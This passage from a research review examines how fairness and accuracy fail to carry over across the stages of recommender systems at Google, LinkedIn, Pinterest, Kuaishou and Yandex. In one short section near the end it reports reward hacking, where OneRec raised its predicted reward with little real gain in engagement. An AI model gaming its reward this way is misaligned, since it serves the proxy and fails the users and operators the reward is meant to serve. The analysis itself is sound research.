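With independent scores, fixing both components almost eliminates the gap, but fixing only one leaves most of it. The second component matters more because the scores are multiplied, so the effect of a difference depends on its relative size, and 5 is 25% more than 4 while 10 is only 11% more than 9.

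With anti-correlated scores, nearly half of the gap remains even though both components are fair. This may be because the two groups' final scores differ in spread. Group B's strengths and weaknesses offset each other, so its final scores bunch in the middle, with about two thirds of the spread of group A's. Group A then takes most of the places at the very top, which carry a large share of the exposure. The theorem allows this because it guarantees each group only an equal share of the top half. Wang and colleagues instead say the anti-correlation breaks the theorem's symmetry condition, but this is less likely because the final scores in this set-up should still be roughly symmetric.

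The researchers also tried a cruder fix that rescales each group's scores to an average of 0 and a common spread. On the anti-correlated data, rescaling only the second component left a gap of 0.15, but rescaling both left a gap of 0.39. Multiplying the scores may be part of the problem, because an item below average on both components now has two negative scores, and their product is positive.

The fixes worked better in a test on public data. Wang and colleagues ranked people in a German credit dataset by the product of four attributes, including their age and the size of their loan. Fixing all four reduced the exposure gap between men and women from 0.22 to 0.07.

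### The production system

Google's recommender multiplied the outputs of a click model and two models of user satisfaction, which Wang and colleagues call Satisfaction 1 and Satisfaction 2. They don't identify the product or the two groups of items, A and B. At the start, the system ordered 74.1% of pairs correctly when the user had clicked on group B's item, but only 58.6% when the user had clicked on group A's, a gap of 15.46 percentage points.

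The researchers simulated the fixes in several ways. One matched the groups' scores, as in step 2. Another matched the groups' differences in score between clicked and unclicked items, which guarantees that each component has a pairwise accuracy gap of zero.

| Component fixed | Final gap, matching scores | Final gap, matching differences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1546 | 0.1546 |
| Click model | 0.0886 | 0.0935 |
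| Satisfaction 1 | 0.0762 | 0.0739 |
| Satisfaction 2 | 0.1248 | 0.1211 |
| All three | 0.0236 | 0.0222 |

The 0.0222 in the bottom row is the most direct measurement of the unfairness that composition adds in this system. All three components were perfectly fair by this measure, yet the final ranking now favoured group A by about two percentage points. Fairness did fail to compose, but the gap was small compared with the original 15 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the good result to correlation among the components, which tended to favour the same items, unlike the models in the bookshop.

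The effects of the separate fixes also nearly add up, so someone could have predicted the combined result quite accurately by simulating only the single fixes. When the researchers matched scores, the three single fixes reduced the gap by 0.066, 0.078 and 0.030, or 0.174 in total. Fixing everything moved it by 0.178, from 0.155 in favour of B to 0.024 in favour of A.

Testing each component in isolation would have been a poorer guide to which fix would help most. Measured alone, Satisfaction 2 had a slightly larger gap than the click model (0.108 against 0.102), but fixing it helped the final ranking less than half as much. Counterfactual testing shows this difference because it measures the whole ranking after each change.

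Matching scores made the ranking fairer partly by making it worse for group B. Accuracy rose from 58.6% to 67.8% for group A but fell from 74.1% to 65.5% for group B. Matching differences avoided this loss, but it requires data on which item the user clicked, which a live model doesn't have when it ranks.

### Retraining the models

Wang and colleagues then retrained the actual models. They added a penalty to each model's training objective:

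loss = ranking error + λ × difference between the groups

The difference is between two distributions of score gaps between clicked and unclicked items, one for pairs where the user chose group A's item and one for pairs where the user chose group B's. A larger λ trades more accuracy for fairness. The penalty follows a method from *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching* (Prost, Qian and colleagues, 2019).

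The final gap was 0.080 with the penalty on the click model alone, 0.088 with it on Satisfaction 1 alone, and 0.067 with it on Satisfaction 2 alone. Applying the penalty to all three models, still separately, reduced the gap to 0.013. The system was training continuously on new data, so these figures are not strictly comparable with the simulated ones, and Wang and colleagues give no new baseline. But the main conclusion held, since no single fix was enough and all three together nearly closed the gap.

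In the simulation, Satisfaction 1 was the best model to fix first, followed by the click model and then Satisfaction 2. Training reversed this order, so a team that used the simulation to decide where to start would have chosen the model that helped least. Wang and colleagues call the two sets of results consistent, but the results agree only on the benefit of fixing every model. The reversal could be noise, since there is only one figure per model and no margins of error. The penalty may also have worked better on some models than on others, whereas the simulation assumed that every fix worked completely.

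The retraining results don't include the accuracy for each group or the effect on users, but earlier work at Google gives some idea of both. Beutel and colleagues applied a similar penalty to the ranking model of a production recommender, which had been less accurate for items from a small subgroup than for other items. The gap fell from 35.6% to 2.6%, partly because accuracy for the other items dropped. User engagement stayed about the same in most live experiments, but the subgroup made up only about 0.2% of all items, which makes this result less reassuring.

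### Later evidence and the stages left out

No other company appears to have published a direct replication. The nearest follow-up, also from Google, is *Towards A Scalable Solution for Improving Multi-Group Fairness in Compositional Classification* (Atwood, Tian and colleagues, 2023). It examines a production policy filter that has a separate classifier for each rule and removes an item if any classifier's score passes a threshold. The researchers wanted the filter to have an equally low rate of wrongful removals across groups. It wrongly removed acceptable content from two minority groups more often than from the baseline population.

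Penalising unfairness in the individual classifiers reduced the ratio of each minority group's error rate to the baseline rate. The ratio fell to 65% of its original value for one group and 83% for the other, while average classifier performance fell by 4%. Atwood and colleagues don't disclose the original ratios, so the remaining unfairness could still be large. Their method also trained every classifier to treat the groups alike on content that broke none of the rules, which required information about the whole filter's correct decision, so the fix was not purely component-level. The study provides evidence that fairness fixes to individual classifiers carry over when an OR combines their decisions, but not that the filter caught more banned content.

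Results from outside Google are less encouraging. Gohar, Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning*, examined 168 ensembles, models that pool the predictions of several smaller ones. In one that assessed loan applicants, the difference between men and women in favourable predictions was 0.203. Removing two of its models reduced the difference to 0.148, although both were fair when tested alone. None of the ensembles was a recommender, but they were ordinary models that people had shared online, rather than examples built to show this failure.

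Google's recommender multiplies predictions, which also limits how far the result extends, because Hsu and colleagues found that weighted sums are the usual design. The reasoning behind the symmetry theorem also works for sums if the predictions themselves, rather than their logarithms, are symmetric. This condition is harder to meet for rare actions such as resharing, where most predicted probabilities are close to zero and a few are much higher.

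Prost, Packer and colleagues (2022) found in *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness* that comparing items separately for each user and comparing them across all users can lead to opposite conclusions about the same recommender's fairness. Wang and colleagues measured fairness in production only by the pairwise gap, so their result doesn't establish that exposure became more equal.

Fixing every component also requires every team to take part. Judging by the Google figures, a substantial gap may remain if one of three teams does nothing. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people who build recommender systems at large technology companies, and found that key challenges included making time for fairness work and communicating across teams.

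Finally, the production test included no ad auction and began after retrieval. Both items in every pair had already reached the ranker, so the metric doesn't account for items that retrieval never fetched. Beutel and colleagues state that their metric assumes retrieval is in some sense fair, and they call for research on how bias in retrieval affects the final ranking. *Representation Online Matters* (2023) describes how Pinterest diversified the skin tones in its recommendations during ranking and also during retrieval, so that a varied set of images would reach the ranker.

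## LinkedIn's analysis of retrieval and serving weights

Google tested fairness to the items in a ranking, whereas Hsu and colleagues use job recommendations to examine fairness to the people who read the ranking. They ask how retrieval and serving weights can leave some groups of job seekers worse off even when every model is fair. They first released this work in 2024, and a workshop on fairness metrics published it in its 2025 proceedings.

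LinkedIn's fairness policy for its models does not establish whether their fairness survives in production. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes one standard for candidates ranked for recruiters and another for people viewing job recommendations. Equally qualified candidates should get similar scores whatever their group. People viewing job recommendations should get a minimum quality of service, which LinkedIn checks by comparing model performance and product metrics across groups. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee equitable outcomes, which they leave to a separate "product equity" strategy.

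### What a group gets from its recommendations

Hsu and colleagues measure a group's benefit by what its members actually do, weighted by how much they value each action. If Y(click) is 1 when a user clicks on the recommended job and 0 otherwise, and v(click) is the value of a click to the user's group, then

utility = average of [v(click) × Y(click) + v(view) × Y(view) + v(apply) × Y(apply)]

The values v belong to the users, while the company's staff choose the serving weights w. The ranking score is the same kind of sum, with w in place of v and predicted probabilities in place of Y.

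If the predictions are perfectly calibrated, weights proportional to a group's true values make the ranking score a fixed multiple of a job's expected utility, so the job with the highest score is also the best one for the group. Only the ratios between the weights matter, since doubling all of them leaves the order unchanged.

Noisy predictions complicate this. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, model a ranker that has to choose between a better and a worse item. If nobody tries to game the ranking, the best weight on an action is proportional to

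(how much likelier the action is on the better item) ÷ (variance of the prediction)

Applications are much rarer than clicks, so a model may predict them less reliably. The best weight on applications could then be lower than one based on users' values alone. It could also differ between two groups of users with identical values if the site has much less data on one of them.

### One set of weights for everyone

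An invented example with two jobs shows how shared weights can harm a group. Job A has a click probability of 0.30 and an application probability of 0.02, while job B has 0.10 for both. These probabilities are the same for everyone, and the models predict them perfectly. With a weight of 1 on both clicks and applications, job A scores 0.32 and job B scores 0.20, so everyone sees job A.

Suppose managers on the site value clicks and applications equally, because many of them only want to keep an eye on the market. The weights suit them, and they get a utility of 0.32. Recent graduates need a job, and their true values are 0.2 for a click and 1.8 for an application:

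Job A: 0.2 × 0.30 + 1.8 × 0.02 = 0.096

Job B: 0.2 × 0.10 + 1.8 × 0.10 = 0.20

The graduates get less than half of what they would have gotten from job B. An audit of the click and application models would find no error for either group.

Hsu and colleagues' theorem on this problem sets an upper limit on the gap between groups that share one set of weights. An upper limit allows a gap without proving that there is one, so the two jobs are needed to show that it can happen. A short calculation shows why the mismatch between weights and values matters. The ranker chose job A, so A's score under w is at least as high as B's. The graduates' loss from seeing A therefore cannot exceed

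[v(click) − w(click)] × [P(click on B) − P(click on A)] + [v(apply) − w(apply)] × [P(apply to B) − P(apply to A)]

This comes to 0.16 + 0.064 = 0.224, against an actual loss of 0.104. The limit shrinks to zero as the weights approach the group's values. It is also zero if the jobs on offer all have the same probabilities, so even a group with unusual values loses nothing in that case.

LinkedIn's current search engine makes predictions of this kind. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model that predicts a job's relevance and the chances that the member will click, apply, shortlist it, dismiss it or mark it as a bad fit. One of the paper's experiments suggests that rankings may be less sensitive to weights than the two-job example implies. In LinkedIn's search for people, a change in training made the predicted probabilities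 of rare actions, such as following someone, about five times higher on average. If the serving weights are fixed, this is roughly equivalent to multiplying the weights on those actions by five. Yet the researchers found no statistically significant change in ranking quality when they ranked results by a weighted combination of the predictions. They may have adjusted the weights to compensate, and rankings could have become worse for a small group of searchers without noticeably changing the average.

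There is more direct evidence that weights affect which content people see, though this is a different property from fairness. Milli and colleagues chose weights for a dataset of about 70 million web links shared on Facebook, aiming only to increase value to users. The new weights also reduced misinformation.

### Searching for better weights

Hsu and colleagues propose searching for weights that do well on both total utility and equality between groups. They treat the pipeline as a closed box, using methods such as Bayesian optimisation. The search tries some weights, measures the utility each group gets and fits a statistical model to the results so far. It then uses this model to pick the next weights to try, favouring those that look promising or whose results are uncertain. Each trial measures the combined effect of retrieval, the models and the weights, so the researchers don't have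 to work out how these interact.

The measure of equality comes from Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Representation-Aware Experimentation*. For two groups with average outcomes a and b, their formula simplifies to

inequality = [(a − b) / (a + b)]²

It is 0 when the groups are equal and 1 when one group gets everything. (The version printed by Hsu and colleagues gives 1 for equal groups, although their text says 0, so anyone reusing it should check which way it runs.) Applied to the two jobs, with as many graduates as managers, it gives these results:

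| Serving weights (click, apply) | Managers' utility | Graduates' utility | Average | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) for everyone | 0.32 (job A) | 0.096 (job A) | 0.208 | 0.29 |
| (0.5, 1.5) for everyone | 0.20 (job B) | 0.20 (job B) | 0.200 | 0 |
| Each group's own values | 0.32 (job A) | 0.20 (job B) | 0.260 | 0.05 |

If everyone must share the same weights, a search for utility alone picks job A, because its average is slightly higher. A search that also counts equality would pick job B unless it gave equality very little importance. Picking job B more than doubles the graduates' utility and lowers the average by only 4%.

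Using each group's own values is better still for the graduates and managers taken together, but if the groups are demographic, the site would have to know each member's group when it ranks jobs. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues treat such use of demographic data as a last resort. Shared weights need the data only while staff tune them. A site could also fit weights to what individual members say they want, regardless of group.

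The table also shows a weakness in the equality measure. Moving from the third row to the second makes managers worse off and helps nobody, yet inequality falls to 0. If the search scores results by average utility minus a multiple of inequality, the second row scores higher when the multiplier is above about 1.1 here. The comparison also depends on the scale of each group's values. Doubling the graduates' values to 0.4 and 3.6 would not change which job they prefer, but it would raise their utility from job B to 0.40 and make managers appear to be the disadvantaged group in the third row.

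Hsu and colleagues compared their joint search with random search and with a search for utility alone. Random search shows how much can be gained by trying many weights, and the utility-only search shows whether the equality term makes a difference. They report that the joint approach was effective on four datasets, which included synthetic and real data. But they simulated the group labels and the groups' preferences even for the real data, so the experiments test whether the search can find good weights once the preferences are known. Finding out what a group of job seekers values is probably harder, and clicks alone cannot show how much a click is worth to them.

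The analysis includes no results from LinkedIn's live site. Its utility measure covers a single visit, although someone who returns daily could see job A on Monday and job B on Tuesday. The measure also counts only the viewer's interests. If the site shows job B to every graduate, the employer may receive more applications than it can read and each applicant's chances may fall, but the graduates' measured utility would stay the same.

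LinkedIn has tools for measuring group differences in live use. *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020) describes how the company measured the effect on inequality of every experiment from the previous year. Friedberg and colleagues later built their measure into a LinkedIn system that sends an alert when an experiment has an extreme effect on a group's representation. These experiments compare what members do after a change, so they capture the combined effect of retrieval, models and weights. But they count actions such as job applications without adjusting for how much each group values them. Friedberg and colleagues caution that equal numbers are not the same as fairness, because groups may want different things.

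### When retrieval leaves out the best jobs

If retrieval never fetches job B, no choice of weights can raise the graduates' utility above 0.096. Retrieval could easily miss job B if engineers tune it for clicks, since job A gets three times as many.

Hsu and colleagues calculate a minimum for the final gap by multiplying the gap at retrieval by the smallest preference weight, but this minimum doesn't always hold. The proof subtracts one upper limit from another, which does not produce a lower limit. The theorem also uses the unweighted sum of all outcomes to value the fetched items, so job A counts as better than job B even for graduates. Suppose retrieval fetches only job A for graduates in one city and only job C for graduates in another, and job C has a click probability of 0.12 and an application probability of 0.04. The unweighted totals are 0.32 for job A and 0.16 for job C, so the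 theorem implies a final gap of at least about 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032. But both jobs are worth 0.096 to a graduate, so there is no gap.

A simpler version of the result does hold. If engineers value the fetched jobs by the group's own preferences, the average value of the best fetched job is the most the group can get. When the later stages work perfectly, every group gets its maximum, and the final gap equals the difference between the maximums. To calculate this gap, engineers again need to know what each group values.

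The ceiling can also change from hour to hour. LinkedIn's search retrieves 1,000 candidates, and its ranking model normally scores the top 250. Borisyuk and colleagues report that at busy times the system saves computing power by scoring only 130 on average. The better model would then usually not score a job in 200th place after retrieval, so it couldn't move that job up. If one group of members did most of its searching at busy times, it would get worse service from the same models and weights.

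Retrieval can be unfair to items as well as users. Wang and Joachims (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*, point out that retrieval may pass on an "irrecoverably unfair" set of candidates, for example one with too few relevant products from small businesses. They set a target for the number of relevant items from each group. The system uses past clicks to estimate cautiously how many relevant items the top 10, 20 or 50 from a group would contain, then takes the smallest number that meets the target.

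LinkedIn's researchers tested two versions of the rule on a public search dataset with simulated clicks. Both consistently fetched enough relevant items from each group, even when the relevance model was much less accurate for one group. In that case the rule fetched more items from the disadvantaged group, which gave the ranker more items to rank. The target covers only what retrieval passes on, so a biased ranker could still put all of that group's items at the bottom.

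### Pinterest's changes to both stages

Pinterest ran live experiments on diversifying skin tones in fashion and beauty results, at both retrieval and ranking. Its engineers measured diversity as the share of searches for which every skin-tone range appeared among the top results. Retrieval sets a strict upper limit on this measure, but according to *Representation Online Matters*, a ranker that considers only usefulness may still fill the top places with one skin tone even when the candidates are diverse.

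Pinterest's engineers started with the ranking stage of search, reordering the results to alternate between skin tones, which raised the diversity measure by 250%. A later change made retrieval reserve a minimum share of candidates for under-represented skin tones. With a diversity-aware ranker already in place, this added another 14%.

For recommendations of related products, the engineers changed retrieval to keep a separate list of the closest matches for each skin tone. Diversity rose by 8% among the candidates but by only about 1% in the final results, so a team that measured only retrieval would have overestimated the benefit to users about eightfold. The engineers concluded that they needed to retune the ranking stage to suit the new candidates.

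On the first page that new users see, by contrast, fetching extra candidates and selecting a diverse subset raised the diversity measure by 63%. Pinterest reports only relative changes, so a rise of 250% could mean an increase from 2% of searches to 7%, or from 20% to 70%. Engagement generally held steady or improved. The experiments measured which skin tones appeared in the images, not whether users with different skin tones found the results equally useful.

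## Retrieval and ranking models trained apart or as one

At Pinterest, most of a diversity gain at the retrieval stage disappeared before users saw the results. Researchers have studied this gap between a single stage and the full pipeline more closely for accuracy than for diversity. Accuracy here means how well a system finds the items that people turn out to want. Some researchers have measured what goes wrong when separately trained stages work together. Others, mostly at large companies, have tried to close the gap by replacing the stages with a single model.

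Accuracy is not safety, so these experiments can show how a component test misleads, but not how much harmful content reaches anyone.

### Combining simple retrieval models with a ranker

Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*, built small recommenders from interchangeable parts. Several simple retrieval models, called nominators, each propose one item from their own part of the pool. A ranker then picks one of the proposals to show the user. The researchers measured regret, the difference between the reward from the best item in the pool and the reward from the item shown. It splits exactly between the stages:

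regret = (best item in the pool − best item nominated) + (best item nominated − item shown)

If the best item is worth 1.0, the best nominated item 0.7 and the item shown 0.6, retrieval lost 0.3 and ranking lost 0.1.

The nominators and the ranker each used one of two learning algorithms. One always picked the item with the highest predicted reward, and the other added a bonus for items whose reward was uncertain. Hron and colleagues tried different pairings of these algorithms and varied the size of the item pool, the number of nominators and how many item features each nominator received. The ranker always received every feature.

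On Amazon product review data, the number of nominators made a large difference, while the pairing of algorithms made little. Retrieval caused most of the regret when there were few nominators, and the ranker caused most of it when there were many. The combined systems did much better than a single model with the same limited information as a nominator, because the ranker could correct the nominators' mistakes.

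A nominator's own score was therefore a poor guide to its value in the system. About 10% of the items in the Amazon data earned a reward, so ten nominators guessing at random from separate pools would together include at least one good item about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), which the ranker could then find. This depends on good items being common. If only one item in 1,000 were good, ten random guesses would include one about 1% of the time.

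### Why separate training can fail

Hron and colleagues prove that training the ranker separately does little harm. If the ranker's learning algorithm has a guaranteed limit on regret for any sequence of inputs, that limit still holds when nominators choose the inputs. But the limit covers only the ranker's share of the regret, and the nominators have no similar guarantee.

A simplified version of their example has three items, A, B and C, with average rewards of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. One nominator can propose only A, and the other can propose B or C. The second nominator sees two features of each item and predicts the reward by multiplying each feature by a learned weight and adding the results:

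| Item | Features | True reward | Prediction after training on B and C | Prediction after training on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, −1) | 0.25 | −1 | −0.375 |
| B | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.375 |

The nominator correctly proposes C when trained on only its own two items. When trained on all three, it has to use the same weight for A and C with opposite signs. The best compromise scores C below B, so the nominator proposes B no matter how much data it gets. The ranker then receives only A and B, so even a perfect ranker earns 0.5. Picking one of the three items at random would earn 0.58 on average.

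Training each nominator only on its own items would fix this case, but Hron and colleagues construct another in which that method fails and training on everything works. They prove that either method can leave a regret per recommendation that never shrinks to zero. They describe this as performance on par with random recommendations, because the regret from random choice doesn't shrink to zero either. The theorem doesn't show that the loss is usually as large as in the example with three items. The failures also occur only when a nominator is too simple to fit the data and the division of the items is unlucky.

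Since companies can choose how to divide the items among nominators, Hron and colleagues propose learning the division with a mixture of experts. This trains the nominators together with a "gate" that sets how much each nominator counts for each user and item, so each can specialise in the items it predicts well. With 10 or 20 nominators and 100 product categories, this usually found more correct categories in the first five results than a random division did. It sometimes did worse when there were only 100 training examples per category, probably because the model overfitted. The researchers had no access to a production system, so they couldn't test whether the improvement would hold in one.

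### A gain in the first ten results and a loss further down

Many newer retrieval models work like language models. They write the semantic ID of the item they expect the user to want next, a short code whose parts run from broad categories to fine detail. Companies first train such a model to reproduce users' recorded choices, then often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model proposes items and a reward determines whether training makes each proposal more or less likely. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* that this second step can improve the top of the list while damaging the longer list that a retrieval model passes on.

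In this set-up, the model proposes 16 items for each user in the training data. If the item the user chose next is among them, training raises its score and lowers the scores of the other 15. If it isn't, the model learns nothing from the reward for that user.

The data records only one next item. If a customer buys a desk and then a lamp, but the model had also proposed an office chair, training lowers the chair's score even though it was a sensible guess. Because one network serves everyone, the chair's score also falls for similar customers, including some who will buy a chair next. If the chair isn't among the 16 proposals for those customers, their own data doesn't raise its score again. Items that the model rarely proposes avoid these penalties and end up scoring higher than the chair.

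Chen and colleagues measured the top of the list with NDCG@10, which gives full credit when the user's next item comes first, 63% when it comes second, 29% when it comes tenth and none below that. They also measured hit@500, the share of users whose next item is in the first 500. On Office, a dataset of 3,459 Amazon office products, reinforcement learning raised NDCG@10 from 11.59% to 12.55% but lowered hit@500 from 52.84% to 47.69%. The gain turned into a loss at about the 20th place.

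| Dataset | NDCG@10 before | NDCG@10 after | hit@500 before | hit@500 after | hit@500 with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 11.59% | 12.55% | 52.84% | 47.69% | 52.14% |
| Industrial | 9.05% | 9.48% | 53.23% | 51.72% | 53.63% |
| Beauty | 2.48% | 2.86% | 37.16% | 36.67% | 37.39% |
| Toys | 2.72% | 3.12% | 35.18% | 35.14% | 35.60% |
| Sports | 1.90% | 1.91% | 29.88% | 29.21% | 30.11% |

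If this model passed 500 items to a ranker, even a perfect ranker could recommend the correct next item to only 47.69% of Office users. Retrieval limits accuracy here just as it limited what each group could get in LinkedIn's analysis.

The losses on the other four datasets were much smaller. Toys had almost no loss at 500, although its hit@200 fell by 0.62 points. But on every dataset, between 14% and 22% of the next items that had been in the first 500 dropped out, while others entered. So on Toys, many users lost access to the item they wanted even though the overall hit rate hardly changed. A platform that cared about fairness would need to know who those users were.

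Standard tests miss the loss because they score too few items. Researchers usually have the model generate 50 items but score only the first ten. By that measure, reinforcement learning improved the hit rate by 0.39 points on Office and 0.46 on Industrial. The retrieval systems for which Chen and colleagues found figures pass on between 100 and 1,500 items.

Several experiments support their explanation. In single runs on Office and Industrial, training with rewards but no penalties removed the loss, but also the gain at the top. Training with penalties alone lowered hit@500 by 19 to 21 points. With a different training method, penalising one of the model's own best guesses for each user lowered hit@500 by 4.1 points on Office, while penalising a random item left it about the same. Chen and colleagues also prove that optimising the reward perfectly could not lower the expected hit rate at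 any depth. The loss therefore comes from how training estimates the reward from one recorded choice per user, not from the goal itself.

Their remedy adds one term to the training objective:

loss = reinforcement learning loss + 0.1 × change in the relative scores of 16 other items

Training draws the 16 items from those similar in content to the model's proposals but not among them, and the new term discourages changes to the order they had before reinforcement learning. On Office this recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 points lost, and on the other datasets hit@500 rose slightly above its original level. NDCG@10 did not change significantly. Before reinforcement learning began, the researchers could also identify the users most at risk by adding up the rewards and penalties each item would receive. Office users whose next item had the most negative total lost 23.4 points of hit@500 without the new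 term and 3.1 with it.

Chen and colleagues did not connect the model to a ranker, so the effect on a final list is unknown. It could be smaller than 5 points, because a ranker might never have chosen some of the lost items. They cite similar observations from industry. The online retailer JD found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the hit rate in the first 50 results. A team at the shopping site Taobao, whose system passes along 1,500 candidates, found only a marginal gain from reinforcement learning and has not deployed it.

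### From accuracy to harm

None of these experiments labelled items as harmful. To work out how a loss of recall changes harm, an engineer would have to count the rule-breaking posts that entered and left the candidate set, then measure how strongly the ranker favours those that entered. Failing to fetch a post makes the feed less accurate if the user wanted it, but safer if the post was banned.

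The advice to test a retrieval model on as many results as the next stage uses applies to safety. A team that checked only the model's first ten results for hate speech could miss a post in 300th place, which the ranker might then move to the top.

### OneRec, a single model for short videos

The Chinese video platform Kuaishou has tried to avoid mismatches between stages by merging them. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes a user's history and generates the semantic IDs of a whole batch of videos, with no separate retrieval and ranking. A reward model, trained on past behaviour, predicts how much the user would watch, like or follow. For 1% of the training examples, the system generates 128 batches, and training makes the one with the highest reward more likely and the one with the lowest less likely. In a live test on 1% of Kuaishou's main traffic, watch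 time rose by 1.68%, though the researchers acknowledge weaker results for interactions such as likes.

In a fuller account, *OneRec Technical Report*, Zhou, Deng and colleagues (2025) argue that Kuaishou's old pipeline suffered because different teams' rules and models pursued hundreds of competing goals at different stages. They say it also wasted resources, using more than half of them for communication and storage. They put OneRec's operating cost at 10.6% of the old pipeline's.

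The new reward model combines the predicted actions into a single preference score for each user and video, replacing the hand-set formula that adds up predictions. Staff still choose the weight of each action when they train the reward model.

Zhou and colleagues tested OneRec in two ways. In one, users saw the generative model's own top choices. In the other, the generative model produced candidates and the reward model chose among them. Kuaishou uses 512 candidates in production.

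| Change on Kuaishou's main app | Generative model's own choices | Reward model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.01% | +0.54% |
| Likes | −2.00% | +2.43% |
| Comments | −1.56% | +5.27% |

On Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app, time in the app rose by 0.06% and 1.24%. The single model on its own roughly matched the old chain on this measure and did worse on several others. As Chen and colleagues point out, the better version is again a retrieval stage followed by a selection stage. The same reward now guides both stages, so the retrieval model no longer has a separate objective.

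Part of the gain also came from fresher results. At busy times, Kuaishou's old system showed some users leftover results from an earlier request, and OneRec handled those requests instead. Compared with a version of the old system that gave fresh results for every request, OneRec with selection increased time in the app by 0.20% on the main app and 0.55% on Lite. Freshness alone therefore seems to account for about 0.34% on the main app. The generative model's own choices gained only 0.01%, so they would probably have done worse than the old system with fresh results.

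### Gryphon-v2 and a ranker that looked worse

*Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Tikhonovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a merged model that Yandex, a Russian technology company, tried on its music service. The model replaced a chain of more than 15 retrieval sources, a light ranker and a final ranker. The old chain started with about 10,000 candidates. The merged model processes a user's history once, generates 1,024 semantic IDs, converts them into at most 1,200 tracks and scores each track for several actions. Fixed weights then combine the scores.

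Like the better version of OneRec, Gryphon-v2 still generates candidates and then ranks them. The generator and ranker share a representation of the user but have different training targets. The generator learns to predict the next track that a user will like or listen to at length, while the ranker learns to imitate a much larger model that needs too much compute to run for every request.

In a live experiment with 8% of eligible users in each group, Gryphon-v2 increased the number of people listening for at least seven minutes a day by 1.41% and reduced the share of unfinished tracks by 9.65%. But when its ranking part was tested alone offline, it scored 0.589, below the old production ranker's 0.614. The offline test used pairs of tracks that users had already heard and measured how often each ranker gave the higher rank to the track the user had engaged with more, with extra weight for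 large differences.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gryphon-v2. The old ranker had learned from a year of data, and the tested version of Gryphon-v2 from two weeks. The live version started with four weeks of data and kept learning. The test also used only pairs of tracks that the old chain had chosen to play, so it left out the new tracks that Gryphon-v2 would find. Even so, a team that required each new component to beat the old one on this test would have rejected a system that users listened to more. Lipkina and colleagues say that none of their offline measures covers the whole system, and they treat the live experiment as the main evidence.

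The two companies' results suggest that merging retrieval and ranking can improve accuracy, or at least engagement. The reason is unclear because OneRec and Gryphon-v2 also changed the models, the training data and the computing budget.

### Conflicts that move into the reward

Merging retrieval and ranking under one reward removes some conflicts, such as when retrieval is optimized for clicks and the ranker for something else. But people still have to decide how much watch time, comments, creators' interests and advertising income should count, and they now make that decision when they design the reward.

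Live tests of a later version show how much the choice of reward matters. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares training with a reward model to training with a reward based on actual watch time and dislikes. On the main app, both raised time in the app by about 0.3%, so a team that looked only at that measure would have considered the two systems equivalent. But comments rose by 15.5% with the reward model and by 0.9% with the behaviour-based reward.

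A model may also raise its reward without improving what the reward is meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, letting the model learn from its own latest outputs raised the predicted rate of video viewing by 5.6% but time in the app by only 0.04%, a result they attribute to slight reward hacking. The behaviour-based reward in OneRec-V2 is meant to avoid this problem. It gives +1 to videos the user watched for unusually long compared with others of similar length, −1 to videos the user disliked, and 0 to the rest. However, a harmful video that someone watches to the end without pressing "dislike" could still earn +1.

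Zhou and colleagues report a failure like the one that Chen and colleagues found. After reinforcement learning, more than half of the codes that OneRec generated matched no real video, so the team added a reward for valid codes. When they applied it only to the five most likely of 128 outputs, all five soon became valid, but the share of valid codes among all 128 rose and then fell. Applying the reward to five random outputs instead brought that share to 95%. So a property can hold for the outputs checked during training and fail for the rest, even within a single model.

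### Policy filters and ads around a merged model

The closest thing to a safety measurement in these papers concerns content farms, which are accounts that mass-produce clipped and recycled videos. Zhou and colleagues found that OneRec showed significantly more of these videos than the old system did unless a filter followed it. They then changed training to multiply the reward for content-farm videos by a factor between 0 and 1 whenever their share exceeded a chosen level. Exposure to the videos fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app stayed stable.

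This is evidence that a merged model can worsen a content problem while improving engagement, and that changing the reward can reduce the problem. However, most of these videos are poor rather than dangerous. Zhou and colleagues don't report how large the original increase was, so the reduction may not have brought exposure back to its old level.

This control resembles demotion and has a similar weakness, although they present it as something that traditional systems cannot offer. Suppose the model proposes three videos with rewards of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the first comes from a content farm. Training favours videos whose reward is above the group's average. If the penalty halves the first reward to 0.3, the average is 0.23, and training still favours the content-farm video. Demotion in a chain can also take effect as soon as staff change a number, whereas a new reward works only after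 further training. Chen and colleagues' results suggest another risk, that a penalty on one kind of video might spread through the shared network to similar but acceptable videos, though nobody has tested this for harmful content.

Deletion works as well in a single model as in a chain of separate ones. Gryphon-v2 can generate only codes that match tracks in the catalogue, so it cannot recommend a banned track that Yandex has removed. But classifiers and human reviewers still have to identify banned content, because neither OneRec nor Gryphon-v2 does so.

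The ad auction also appears to remain separate. Zhou and colleagues list commercial needs among the aims a reward could include, but their main tests concern video recommendations, and Lipkina and colleagues tested a music feed. A platform that merged retrieval and ranking this way would still have to combine the result with ads and policy filters, which have separate objectives.

Some of the old mismatch remains inside the generative model too. In *Bringing Reasoning to Generative Recommendation Through the Lens of Cascaded Ranking*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that generating a semantic ID one part at a time works like a chain of rankers, because each choice limits the later ones. The first part might select sports products, the next basketball and the last shoes. They found that models give popular codes too much probability and that the excess grows from the first part to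 the second. Merging the stages therefore doesn't guarantee that less popular items get a fair chance of being shown.

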